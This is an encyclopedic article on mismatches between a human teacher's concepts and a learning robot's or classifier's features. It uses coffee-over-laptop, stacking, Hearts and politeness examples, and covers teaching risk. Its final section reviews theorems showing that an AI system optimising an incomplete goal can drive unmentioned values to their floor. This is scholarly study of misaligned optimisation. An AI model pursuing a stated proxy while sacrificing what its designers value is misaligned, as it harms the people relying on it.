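# Mismatch between a human teacher's concepts and a machine learner's representation

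## Teachers, learners, features and explanations

The teacher is the person who labels, demonstrates, corrects or explains to convey a goal or a classification, and the learner is the machine that changes its behaviour in response. A concept mismatch exists when the teacher relies on a distinction that has no adequate counterpart in the learner. Roboticists discuss the problem as "representation misalignment" or "hypothesis space misspecification". It can arise wherever people convey goals to machines, whether by pushing a robot's arm or by typing a sentence.

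### Coffee and a laptop

A robot arm carries a full cup of coffee across a desk. It takes the shortest route, which passes over an open laptop, and its owner calls out, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" (The owner's sentence comes from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), which presents FLEX, a system that uses language to edit a robot's features.) Suppose that this robot has no feature for laptops and measures only the length of a path and how far the cup tilts along it.

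The robot can interpret part of the sentence. A speech recogniser turns the sound into words, and a parser identifies a prohibition, an event, a substance and a place. The robot then has to connect those words with things it can measure. It can connect "spill" with the cup's tilt, because a level cup spills less, so it raises its penalty on tilt. It can't measure anything that corresponds to "on my laptop". When it searches for a path again under the new penalty, it finds the same route over the laptop and only holds the cup a little straighter.

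The robot cannot favour a path that keeps clear of the laptop, because neither of its two numbers depends on where the laptop is. Its collision checker may register the laptop as a solid object, like a stack of books, and keep the arm from hitting it, but would still let the arm carry coffee twenty centimetres above it. The robot also misses what the owner left unsaid: that liquid ruins electronics, that the phone beside the laptop deserves the same care, and that tea would be as bad as coffee. Attaching a language model to the robot would not solve this by itself. The model could write fluently about laptops and liquids, but the route would stay the same until something turned that text into a quantity the path planner can compute.

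### Features, representations and reward functions

A feature is a measurable property of a situation that a learner can use. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) gives a simple example, a laptop feature for a robot carrying coffee. It stays at zero while the robot's hand is more than 0.3 metres from the laptop, then rises as the hand comes closer and reaches 0.3 directly above it. The formula uses only horizontal distance, which makes sense because spilled coffee falls. Another feature, for the cup, is zero when the cup is upright and grows as it tips. The owner's concept of her laptop is far richer than this formula, since it includes that the laptop is hers, is expensive and holds unsaved work, but the formula may be enough for carrying coffee.

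A learner's representation is the set of features and internal distinctions through which it takes in its inputs. The teacher has a representation too. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines the two separately. The person and the robot observe the same situation through different senses, and each turns its observations into its own summary of what matters for the task. The person judges behaviour by her summary, but the robot interprets her input as if she had based it on the robot's.

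A reward function is a rule that scores situations or behaviour by how well they serve the goal. A common simple form is linear:

R = θ·Φ = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

Here each Φ is the total of one feature along a path, and each θ is a weight that expresses how much that feature counts and in which direction. The robot takes the path with the highest R. With invented numbers, the two-feature robot faces this choice:

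| | Weight θ | Path over the laptop | Path around the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in metres | −1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Total tilt | −2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reward R | | −1.4 | −1.9 |

The path over the laptop scores higher. Raising the penalty on tilt widens the gap, because the detour is longer and also tilts the cup more. The detour scores higher only if 0.3θ₁ + 0.1θ₂ is greater than zero, which requires at least one positive weight, so the robot would have to be rewarded for longer journeys or for tilting the cup. If we add a third feature, closeness to the laptop, with a total of 0.9 on the direct path and 0 on the detour, and give it a weight of −1, the direct path's score drops to −2.3 while the detour's stays at −1.9, and the robot takes the detour.

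The learner's hypothesis space is the set of all rules or goals it could learn, given its representation. For the two-feature robot, that means every pair of weights (θ₁, θ₂), which one can picture as a flat plane. The owner's goal needs a third axis, but more teaching only moves the robot's estimate around on the plane. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that techniques for learning goals from people usually assume that the person's goal is already in the space. Keeping track of uncertainty does not help, because a learner that spreads its belief over many hypotheses still assumes that one of them is right.

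Designers can supply a larger space. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) feed a neural network nineteen numbers that give the position and rotation of the robot's hand and of the objects and the person around it. The network can in principle compute "distance to the laptop" from these numbers, but it could not if they left out the laptop's position.

### How a learner infers a goal from behaviour

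The learner does not know θ and has to estimate it from what the teacher does. Estimating it from demonstrations is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. The usual assumption is that the teacher is noisily rational, meaning that she tends to choose paths that score well under her own reward function but sometimes slips. The probability that she shows a given path is proportional to exp(β θ·Φ), so each extra unit of reward multiplies the path's odds by the same factor. The number β describes how reliable she is. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit her choices become perfectly optimal. The learner uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of weights that make her behaviour likely. Suppose that the robot has the laptop feature, that β is 1, that only the two paths above exist, and that the robot initially gives equal probability to a laptop weight of 0 and one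 of −1. The detour has a probability of 0.38 under the first hypothesis and 0.60 under the second. One demonstration of the detour therefore raises the probability of the second hypothesis from 50 to 61 per cent, and three raise it to 80 per cent. A robot without the laptop feature cannot compare these hypotheses because it has no laptop weight to estimate.

### What labels, demonstrations, corrections and explanations convey

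Suppose the owner watches the cup pass over the laptop and presses a button marked "bad". A label like this, in a yes-or-no classification, carries one bit of information, as *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) notes. The learner can conclude that something was wrong with the path, but has to guess whether the fault was its length, the tilt or something else. If the owner instead compares two paths and picks the better one, the learner again gets at most one bit. For a linear reward function, a preference for path a over path b gives a single inequality, θ·(Φ(a) − Φ(b)) ≥ 0. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes this as a cut through the space of possible weights, after which the learner keeps one side.

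A demonstration gives the robot more information. The owner takes hold of the arm and guides the cup around the laptop herself. Jeon and colleagues treat this as a choice from all the paths she could have shown, so a single demonstration yields a long list of inequalities, one for each path she did not choose. It does not reveal the reason for her choice. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who concentrates on keeping the cup upright and so passes the laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell from this whether the distance was unimportant to her or she had too much to attend to. In their version of the noisily rational model, each feature has its own β, which represents how consistently the person attended to it, and the feature's influence on the path depends on the product of that β and the weight θ. The product is zero if she does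 not care about the laptop or if she cares but was not paying attention to it, so the demonstrations look the same in both cases.

A correction, unlike a demonstration, improves on a particular imperfect attempt by the learner (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*). When the owner pushes the arm sideways in mid-route, the robot bends the rest of its path smoothly to fit the push. How much it learns depends on how it interprets the push. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a correction as a single inequality that ranks the corrected path above the original. Jeon and colleagues also allow an interpretation in which the owner chose this push over every other push she could have made. Either way, the robot learns from the difference in features between the old path and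 the new one. In an example from *Optimal Transport for Correctional Learning* (2023), corrected paths that pass further from a laptop raise the weight on distance to the laptop. If the same push moves the two-feature robot from the direct path to the detour, the difference consists only of 0.3 metres of extra length and 0.1 of extra tilt, because neither feature measures distance to the laptop, which was the whole reason for the push.

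An explanation can give the reason outright. The owner's sentence is phrased as a prohibition, but it does more than forbid one movement, because it conveys what matters (the laptop) and why (a spill would damage it). *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instructions, which pick out an action, from descriptions, which give the value of a feature. The instruction "Go left around the laptop" is useless on a desk where the laptop stands on the left, but the description "Being near the laptop is bad" holds on any desk. In the paper's model, a description pairs a feature with a number, such as "blue, −2", and the learner rules out every reward function that disagrees. There are six features with five possible values each, so if every combination is possible, the learner starts with 5⁶, or 15,625, reward functions. One description leaves 3,125, whereas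 a yes-or-no label can at best halve the number on average.

A teacher who describes a rule also identifies the relevant feature, which a demonstration can't do directly. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) built a game in which one player teaches another which coloured shapes are worth collecting. When the teacher picks up a pink circle, the learner can't tell whether the colour, the shape or the combination earned the points. The teacher can resolve this by typing "pink circles", provided that the learner can see pink. Some teachers could see what every object was worth throughout the game but not its colour or shape, so they could not put the rule in the learner's terms. Demonstration requires less common ground, since the teacher only has to collect the good objects.

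An explanation therefore conveys more than the other kinds of teaching only when the learner can represent its terms. A word's grounding is its link to what it picks out in the learner's perception or action, and Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues assume that teacher and learner share these links from the start. A learner that takes descriptions literally rules out the weights that contradict them. The two-feature robot has weights only for length and tilt, and no setting of those weights contradicts a statement about laptops. The statement therefore rules out none of the candidates, although it could have ruled out four fifths of them if the robot had been able to represent laptops.

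Vague instructions are a separate problem from missing features. Hwang and colleagues consider an owner who tells a robot only "Stay away", which could refer to the laptop, the table or the person. A robot with features for all three can list the possible readings and use a demonstration to choose among them. But if the owner means the laptop and the robot has no feature for it, the list will not include the right reading, however clearly the owner speaks.

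A learner can usually use only part of a real explanation. Suppose an owner tells a robot carrying a cup, "Don't spill on my laptop", and the robot can represent "don't spill" but not "on my laptop". When the owner sees the robot hold the cup straighter, she has some reason to believe that it understood the whole sentence. What happens to the part of an explanation that the learner cannot represent?

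## Four ways a concept can be missing from a learner

A concept can be missing from a learner in four ways. A robot carrying coffee may have no feature that registers a laptop. It may have that feature but lack the fact that liquid ruins electronics, or have the fact but no way to measure whether the cup is full. Or it may apply the word "laptop" to fewer things than its owner does. These failures need different repairs, but they look alike from outside because in each case the robot carries the coffee over something it should avoid.

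| Condition | Definition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Not representable | No rule in the learner's hypothesis space draws the teacher's distinction | Look for situations with correct labels that none of the learner's rules can fit |
| Not derivable | The learner can represent the conclusion but cannot reach it from what it knows and what the teacher tells it | Add a missing fact, in terms the learner already has, and see whether the conclusion follows |
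| Not operational | The learner can derive the concept but cannot test for it or act on it with its sensors, actions and time | Supply the missing reading by hand, or allow more time, and see whether the learner acts correctly |
| Different boundary | The learner can apply its concept, but the concept covers more, fewer or other cases than the teacher's | Compare verdicts on borderline cases, correct the learner, and try it on new ones |

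### When no rule draws the distinction

On Monday the owner's laptop lies under the direct path across the desk, and she labels a movement along that path "bad". On Tuesday the laptop is on a shelf, and she labels the same movement "good". The robot that measures only length and tilt gets a length of 1.0 and a total tilt of 0.2 on both days, so any rule it could learn would give both movements the same label. This pair alone proves that her distinction is not representable for the robot, so more labels won't help.

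Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, uses the term "feature-blindness" for a learner without access to features that distinguish the objects. A learner can also have all the features it needs but fail because the rules it can choose from are too simple. For example, a text classifier might receive two 0-or-1 features for each message, whether the style is formal (f) and whether the recipient is a stranger (s). Its teacher finds formality polite towards strangers but cold towards friends, and finds a casual style polite only towards friends. A linear classifier computes af + bs + c and outputs "polite" when the result is above zero. Classifying the two polite combinations correctly requires c > 0 and a + b + c > 0, which add up to a + b + 2c > 0. Classifying the two impolite ones correctly requires a + c ≤ 0 and b + c ≤ 0, which add up to a + b + 2c ≤ 0, so no choice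 of weights gets all four right. This is a version of Meek's example, the exclusive-or function, and adding a third feature that is 1 only for formal messages to strangers would solve the problem.

Bobu and colleagues measure how far a robot's representation falls short of a person's:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ·dim(Φ_R)

o_H and o_R are what the person and the robot observe of the same situation, and φ_H and φ_R turn those observations into each party's summary of what matters. The matrix F maps the robot's summary to an estimate of the person's. The sum adds up the squared errors of this estimate over all situations, and the formula uses the F that minimizes this sum. The last term is a penalty of λ for each dimension of the robot's representation, because irrelevant features can lead to spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data by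 accident. A higher ψ means better alignment.

The coffee robot shows how the measure works. Suppose the owner's summary consists of length, tilt and closeness to the laptop. On Monday the direct path has a closeness of 0.9, and the detour, with a length of 1.3 and a tilt of 0.3, has a closeness of 0. From these two paths alone, F can rebuild closeness perfectly as 6.75 × length − 29.25 × tilt, even though this formula uses no information about the laptop. On Tuesday the direct path has the same length and tilt but a closeness of 0, so F must give the same value for both days. The best it can do is output 0.45, which leaves an error of 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405. A laptop feature would remove this error but add another penalty of λ, so it improves the score if λ is below 0.405.

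Bobu and colleagues restrict F to linear maps because a more complicated map could need many labels to learn. A robot that works directly from camera images may therefore score badly even though the images show the laptop clearly. In one of their comparisons, features that people had taught a robot one at a time had a third of the alignment error of raw observations, but this advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy. The measure also requires φ_H, which no one can inspect directly, so a robot would have to estimate it by asking the person for labels.

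### Errors of representation, learning and labelling

A wrong answer does not prove that the learner lacks a concept. Meek considers a classifier that learns from a teacher's labelled examples and features, and divides its errors into four types:

- A mislabelling error arises when the teacher gives an object the wrong label and the learner reproduces it.
- A representation error arises when no rule the learner could learn fits all the correct labels.
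- A learner error arises when such a rule exists but the learning algorithm picks a different one.
- A boundary error is a mistake on a new object that disappears once the teacher adds the object, correctly labelled, to the training set and retrains the learner.

Meek proves that these types cover every case. If the learner gets a training object wrong, either the training set contains a wrong label or all its labels are right. In the second case, the mistake is a learner error if some learnable rule fits the labels and a representation error if none does. If the learner gets an object outside the training set wrong, the teacher adds it with its correct label and retrains. Either the mistake disappears or the same argument applies to the enlarged set.

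A designer can rule out learner errors by choosing a consistent algorithm, one that fits the training set whenever any of its rules can. Meek shows that the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar known object, is consistent. Plain logistic regression, a common linear classifier, is also consistent, though it can lose this property when designers penalise large weights to help it generalise. If a consistent algorithm is retrained after every new label, only mislabelling and representation errors remain in the training set, and no algorithm can reliably tell them apart. When the robot receives opposite labels for two paths that look identical to it, either the owner mislabelled one or a feature is missing.

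Meek proposes showing the teacher an "invalidation set", the smallest set of labelled examples that still produces an error. For a nearest-neighbour learner, this set contains at most two examples. For a consistent linear classifier, it contains at most two more than the number of features, so at most four for the coffee robot. An owner who sees Monday's and Tuesday's paths side by side can confirm that she meant both labels and that the laptop had moved.

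Fitting the labels is a weak test of whether a learner has a concept. If a nearest-neighbour learner is given each object's serial number as a feature, no two objects have identical features, so it can fit any labels. Every mistake on a new object then counts as a boundary error, even though serial numbers have nothing to do with what the teacher means. A useful test therefore has to check whether a correction carries over to objects outside the training set.

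### When the learner lacks a background fact

Meek's learner receives labels and features but no explanations, so his scheme has no type for a concept that the learner could express but cannot work out. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) describes a learner that generalises from a single example by working out an explanation, which is a proof of why the example belongs to the concept.

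Their learner has to recognise when it is safe to stack one object on another. It starts with a definition: stacking x on y is safe if y is not fragile or if x is lighter than y. Its one example is a red box on a blue end table, and the box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1. Its background rules state that weight is volume times density, that an object with a smaller weight is lighter, and that an end table weighs 5 by default. The proof takes four steps:

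1. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, so it weighs 0.1.
2. The object underneath is an end table, so it weighs 5.
3. Since 0.1 is less than 5, the box is lighter than the table.
4. Since the box is lighter, it is safe to stack it on the table.

The learner then works backwards through the proof and replaces the particular objects and numbers with variables wherever the steps still hold. This produces the general rule that any object whose volume times density is less than 5 is safe to stack on an end table. The rule doesn't mention colour because no step in the proof used it. A learner that only looked for similarities between examples would have had to consider a vast number of simpler, irrelevant features before the product of volume and density.

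If we delete the rule that an end table weighs 5, the learner can still complete step 1, but it cannot find the table's weight because the example gives no volume or density for the table. Steps 3 and 4 then fail as well. The definition also counts stacking as safe if the table is not fragile, but the rules that Mitchell and colleagues list include none about fragility, although their text mentions one. The learner therefore learns nothing from the example, even though the example and the definition are both correct.

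The learner's hypothesis space has not shrunk. If the teacher typed in the finished rule about end tables, the learner could store and apply it. It could also rebuild the whole proof if she told it only that end tables weigh 5. This distinguishes a failure of derivability from a missing feature, because the coffee robot could not use a fact about laptops even if someone supplied it.

Teachers easily leave such facts out because they seem too obvious to mention. "It's fine, the box is lighter" is a complete explanation for anyone who knows roughly what tables weigh. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that for most real tasks, a learner can't realistically be expected to start with all the background rules it needs. They suggest that an incomplete set could still help the learner focus on what is relevant. Even a weak theory of economics, for example, implies that a company's cash may affect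 its share price and that its president's middle initial probably does not. Adding facts can also cause trouble, since a learner given the true volume and density of an end table may derive two different weights for it. A learner whose causal rules contradict the teacher's can also prove things that she would reject.

### When the learner cannot apply what it can derive

The rules of chess determine whether a given opening move leads to a win or a draw, but no player could carry out the proof. Mitchell and colleagues therefore require a learned definition to use only terms the learner can easily evaluate. In the stacking example, these include volume, density and "less than", but not "safe to stack". In *Explanation-Based Learning*, DeJong and Mooney consider the framework's treatment of this requirement one of its main inadequacies.

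Dietterich and Bennett's *Varieties of Operationality* gives a more exact definition. It describes a problem by a goal, an environment and resource limits, such as thirty seconds to choose a card. A goal is achievable for an agent if the agent responds to it with a sequence of actions that achieves it in that environment within those limits. A concept is testable if the agent can achieve the goal of finding out whether the concept applies. Anyone can check what the agent did, but an observer has to judge whether its actions achieved the goal. When a person teaches a robot, that observer is usually the teacher.

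The standard example is the card game Hearts, in which players try not to collect penalty points. In each round, or trick, everyone plays one card, and whoever plays the highest card of the suit led takes the trick and any points in it. Jack Mostow's program FOO received the advice "avoid taking points". A person first had to write this in the programming language LISP, which the lecture notes *Example Learning System* give as `(avoid (take-points me) (trick))`. FOO then replaced "avoid" with its definition, which turned the advice into the goal of not taking points during the trick. This goal is clear, but a player still cannot tell from it which card to play. Under the rules of the game, a low card in the suit led is less likely to win the trick. Dietterich and Bennett give the reformulated advice as "play low cards in the suit led", which a player can follow by looking at her own hand.

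Mostow and Hayes-Roth, in *Operationalizing Heuristics*, describe this work as turning well-defined expressions a machine cannot execute into ones it can. Some advice is hard to convert because it depends on information the learner does not have. *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational* (Mostow, 1983) gives the example of advice not to lead a suit in which an opponent has no cards left. The player understands this but cannot see the opponents' hands. She can remember who has failed to follow suit, but she learns this only after an opponent has had to play from another suit. Mostow's later program, BAR, could turn the same advice into very different procedures, and a user had to choose among its plans, so even a correct statement of the advice may not determine what a machine does.

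Dietterich and Bennett also point out that if an agent can make a goal operational and then carry it out, the goal must already have been operational for that agent. They resolve this puzzle by separating the agent that reformulates the goal from the agent that acts on it. In a robot with a language model attached, the model would reformulate the goal and the path planner would act on it. Their definition depends on the goal, the agent, the environment and the limits, so a repair can change any of these. The owner could reword the goal, fit the robot with a camera, move the laptop or give the robot more time.

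### When the learner draws the boundary elsewhere

Low cards sometimes win tricks, so a player who follows FOO's version of the advice will still take some points. Making the advice usable changed what it covers, and something similar happens to the stacking rule. The teacher's definition applies to any pair of objects, but the rule that the learner derived from its example covers only end tables, and the two can disagree even about those. A box that weighs 8 is safe on a sturdy end table by the teacher's definition, because the table is not fragile, but the derived rule does not cover it. If a fragile end table weighs only 2, the derived rule accepts a box that weighs 3, because it is based on an assumed table weight of 5, whereas the teacher's definition rules the box out.

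The original box and table cannot reveal these differences, because both definitions classify them the same way. The teacher has to try cases near the boundary, correct the learner where it is wrong, and then try more cases of the same kind. If the learner gets those right, it could already represent the teacher's boundary but needed better examples. If each correction fixes one case and similar cases stay wrong, a missing feature is the more likely cause.

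### Misunderstandings with other causes

A learner can do the wrong thing without any concept mismatch. A robot that can represent every possible meaning of "Stay away" may still pick the wrong one, but it can resolve the ambiguity by asking which one the teacher meant.

Disagreement over weights is harder to spot. A robot may have the laptop feature but give it a weight of −0.1 where the owner's weight is −1. With the earlier numbers, it scores the direct path at −1.49 and the detour at −1.9, so it carries the coffee over the laptop, just as the robot without the feature does. Demonstrations of the detour move its laptop weight towards the owner's, whereas the robot without the feature has no laptop weight to adjust.

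The teacher may also be wrong. If the owner labels Tuesday's path "bad" out of habit, even though the laptop is safely on its shelf, she will probably withdraw the label when she sees the case again. Meek assumes that teachers can correct such mistakes, but he acknowledges that a teacher may be unclear about the concept. In that case, the teacher has no settled boundary to compare with the learner's.

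### "Fragile" and "polite"

An owner says "Careful, that's fragile" to a robot that senses only shape. A glass vase and a steel vase from the same mould look identical to it, so it cannot represent the difference. But if everything with a thin stem in her house is glass, and nothing else is fragile, the robot can correctly classify every object she owns by checking for a thin stem. Whether it can represent "fragile" therefore depends on which objects it will meet. A robot that can also squeeze things gently could tell soft plastic from glass, because the plastic changes shape, but it still couldn't tell glass from steel.

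Suppose we now give the robot a database that lists each object's material, with "glass" entered for the vase. If the robot starts to handle the vase carefully, it already had the concept and a rule connecting glass with fragility, and lacked only a way to detect the material. If its behavior changes only after someone adds the fact that glass breaks easily, the concept was not derivable. If it is equally careful with a toughened oven dish, it has drawn the boundary too widely. If the database has no place to enter a material and the robot has no other feature that separates the two vases, the distinction is not representable.

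"Polite" causes a different difficulty for a text classifier whose only input is how often each word occurs. "I'm not sure you are right" is a tactful way to disagree, and "I'm sure you are not right" is a blunt one, but they contain exactly the same words, so no rule based on word counts can separate them. Most of the classifier's mistakes may be simpler, though. If it marks "Cheers for this" as impolite because "cheers" never appeared in its training data, a labelled example may be enough to correct it. The classifier can therefore make boundary errors on some messages and representation errors on others, and a developer who tests it only on ordinary messages might never find the representation errors.

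Counting pairs of neighbouring words would separate the two sentences about being right, because only one of them contains "not sure". It would not help with "Sit down, please", which is courteous to a guest and impertinent to a judge. The text is identical in both cases, so the classifier would need to know who is being spoken to.

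## How much a missing feature can cost

A robot that cannot detect laptops may ruin one, but it loses nothing by missing the colour of the cup if its owner does not care about colour. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) quantifies this difference as "teaching risk", which depends on what the teacher values and what the learner can see. Teaching risk gives an upper bound on how much reward the learner can lose when, as far as it can tell, it has copied the teacher perfectly.

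### The learner's worldview

In their model, the true reward of a situation s is again a weighted sum of features, w*·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the teacher's features and w* contains her weights, scaled to a unit vector. The learner receives only Aφ(s), where the matrix A is its "worldview". For the coffee robot, which measures length and tilt but not closeness to the laptop, A has two rows, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A cruder robot that measures only the sum of length and tilt would have a single row, (1, 1, 0).

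The learner adds up each feature it can observe along the teacher's demonstrations, giving later steps less weight. It then searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that produces the same totals on average. Let μ be the full list of a policy's totals in the teacher's features. Because the reward is linear, two policies with the same μ earn the same reward. But the learner can compare only Aμ, so it cannot distinguish two policies whose totals differ by a vector in the kernel of A, the set of vectors v for which Av = 0. For the coffee robot, the kernel consists of every change that affects only closeness to the laptop.

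### Teaching risk

The teaching risk is the most reward that one unit of invisible change can add or remove:

ρ(A; w*) = max w*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

This risk equals the length of the projection of w* onto the kernel, which is the size of the part of the teacher's values in directions the learner cannot see. It is 0 if the learner can see everything she values and 1 if it can see none of it. With the earlier weights of −1 for length, −2 for tilt and −1 for closeness, the reward vector has length √6 before scaling, so the coffee robot's risk is 1/√6, or about 0.41. The colour of the cup has a weight of zero, so it adds nothing.

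Haug and colleagues' first theorem turns this into a guarantee. If the learner's totals, as it sees them, are within ε of the teacher's, then

|R(teacher) − R(learner)| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) · diam μ(Π)

The left side is the difference in true reward. On the right, ε is the imitation error that the learner can observe, and σ(A) measures how strongly A registers the direction it registers most weakly, excluding any it misses entirely. If one sensor reports changes at a tenth of their real size, σ(A) can be 0.1, and an observed error of 0.05 may then correspond to a true loss of 0.5. The last factor, diam μ(Π), is the greatest distance between the totals of any two policies, so it measures how much behaviour can vary in this environment. Better imitation reduces ε but does not change the product of risk and diameter.

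The risk alone can't be used to compare tasks, because it depends on the units. If the robot's designers recorded closeness in numbers ten times as large, the weight on closeness would shrink to −0.1 and the risk would drop to about 0.04. The robot would be no safer, because the possible totals would spread out to match.

### Five cells in a row

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of five cells, with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 before scaling. The learner starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. It observes only whether it is in the middle cell, so A = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0).

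The best policy is to go right and then alternate between cells 4 and 5. Its mirror image, which goes left and alternates between cells 1 and 2, is the worst policy. Both cross the middle cell equally often and equally early on average, so the learner computes the same totals for both. A teacher who demonstrates the best policy therefore can't control which of the two the learner adopts. She can limit the possible loss of reward by demonstrating a worse policy, which goes to the middle and then alternates between cells 3 and 4. The only other deterministic policy that gives the learner the same totals as this one alternates between cells 2 and 3. The table gives the average reward per step once the learner is alternating between two cells.

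| Demonstration | Learner copies it | Learner adopts the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Go right, then alternate between cells 4 and 5 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Go to the middle, then alternate between cells 3 and 4 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The second demonstration is safer only in the worst case. If the learner were equally likely to adopt either policy, both demonstrations would average zero.

The learner also cannot recognise the best policy, because it can only assign a value to the middle cell. If that value is positive, the learner should stay near the middle. If it is negative, a learner that starts in cell 2 should turn left instead of crossing. If it is zero, all policies tie. Haug and colleagues prove a general version of this under a technical assumption about the set of possible totals: whenever the risk is above zero, the truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward function the learner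 could hold. They also show that as the risk approaches zero, the policy gets closer to being optimal under at least one of those functions.

The risk falls as the teacher makes more cells visible. The squared weights add up to 2.5, and the risk is the square root of the hidden cells' share of that sum.

| Cells the learner sees | Hidden weights | Teaching risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1 |
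| 3, 5 | −1, −0.5, 0.5 | √(1.5/2.5) ≈ 0.77 |
| 1, 3, 5 | −0.5, 0.5 | √(0.5/2.5) ≈ 0.45 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | −0.5 | √(0.25/2.5) ≈ 0.32 |
| All five | none | 0 |

These figures are worst cases, and the actual loss can be much smaller. Once the learner sees cell 5, only the best policy visits that cell as often as the best demonstration does, so a learner that matches the demonstration exactly loses nothing, even though its risk is still 0.77. When the learner sees only the middle cell, the bound is close to the loss that can actually occur. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy and its mirror image differ by 7.85 in scaled reward, and the bound based on the distance between their totals is 8.30.

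### Choosing which features to teach

Haug and colleagues' algorithm, TRGREEDY, lets the teacher add features one at a time. In each round, she picks the available feature that lowers the risk most and adds it to A as a new row. The learner then imitates her again with its enlarged worldview. In the five-cell example, she would start with cell 5 or cell 1, which lower the risk equally.

They tested the idea in simulated grids divided into square blocks, with one feature per block. In a grid with 100 blocks and random reward weights, they gave learners random worldviews of every size from 1 to 100 dimensions. Performance varied less as the risk fell, but it was often high even at fairly large risks, so the theorem's bound was usually too pessimistic. Learners with poor worldviews did better when later rewards counted for more, because knowing of one good place, however distant, was then enough.

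Teaching random features reduces the risk slowly. A learner that sees 75 random directions out of 100 still has a risk of about 0.5, because a quarter of the squared length of w* remains hidden on average. A teacher who chooses features well therefore has an advantage. In a smaller grid with a few valuable blocks and a few obstacles, TRGREEDY usually taught one of the valuable blocks first. Over 100 random grids, each with 70 random features available, it clearly outperformed random selection. It did slightly worse than a method that simulated the learner's next round for every remaining feature and picked the one with the best result, but that method took far longer and required the teacher to know the learner's algorithm.

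### When a goal leaves out something the teacher values

A learner that imitates can make errors involving features its representation lacks, but nothing pushes it towards the harmful ones. An optimiser can be worse, because protecting something its goal leaves out may make the goal harder to achieve. The coffee robot passes over the laptop because going around it would make the path longer.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, examine this case. A person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but gives a robot a goal that mentions fewer than L of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a floor below which it cannot fall. In their example, the designers of a content recommender care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility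 is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers tell the system to increase only revenue and engagement. With invented starting values, and a goal that simply adds those two attributes, the system goes through these stages:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Stated goal | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
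| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps until the system starts taking resources from attributes that the designers value more at the margin. The final loss is small here because the squared limit makes it wasteful to push an attribute below zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be unlimited under other conditions. For any incomplete goal and any level of utility, however low, a robot that fully optimises the goal will end up at or below that level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. For this to hold, utility and resource use must both be continuous and rise with every attribute. The feasible states that reach any given level of utility must also form a compact set, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns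 can make these sets compact, for example when each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, always takes at least some minimum amount of resources to increase, and yields utility per unit of resources that falls towards zero as it increases. Compactness is also necessary, because without it some incomplete goal lets the robot optimise fully while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

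The loss from a missing feature can depend heavily on that feature's floor. Suppose x and y share a budget of 10, utility is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, and the robot maximises x alone. It lowers y to its floor to make x as large as possible. Utility ends at about −1 if the floor is 0, about −148 if it is −5, and about −22,000 if it is −10. If utility were x + y instead, moving resources from y to x would leave it unchanged and the guarantee would fail, so the theorem does not extend to every linear reward. Many real harms also have a floor, since a laptop the robot has already ruined can't be ruined again.

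Alignment Newsletter, a research digest written mainly by Rohin Shah, welcomed the theorem as a formal version of the familiar worry that a system will usually push to an extreme whatever its designers forget to specify. But Shah wrote in the same issue that he does not much like modelling AI risk as a utility maximiser with the wrong reward function. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives a reason the damage may vary. If extreme values are more common in the true goal than in the error of its stand-in, strong optimisation remains useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

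In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that most known cases of systems exploiting a faulty objective are benign, and say it is unclear how easily designers could avoid the scenario that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. They prove that a sufficiently capable agent needs a prohibitive amount of information about its designer's preferences to be safe. Their proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the value of others. This is a strong assumption for teaching by explanation, because a sentence like "keep liquids away from electronics" covers many different outcomes. They also show that a crude objective can be useful if designers limit how hard the agent optimises it.

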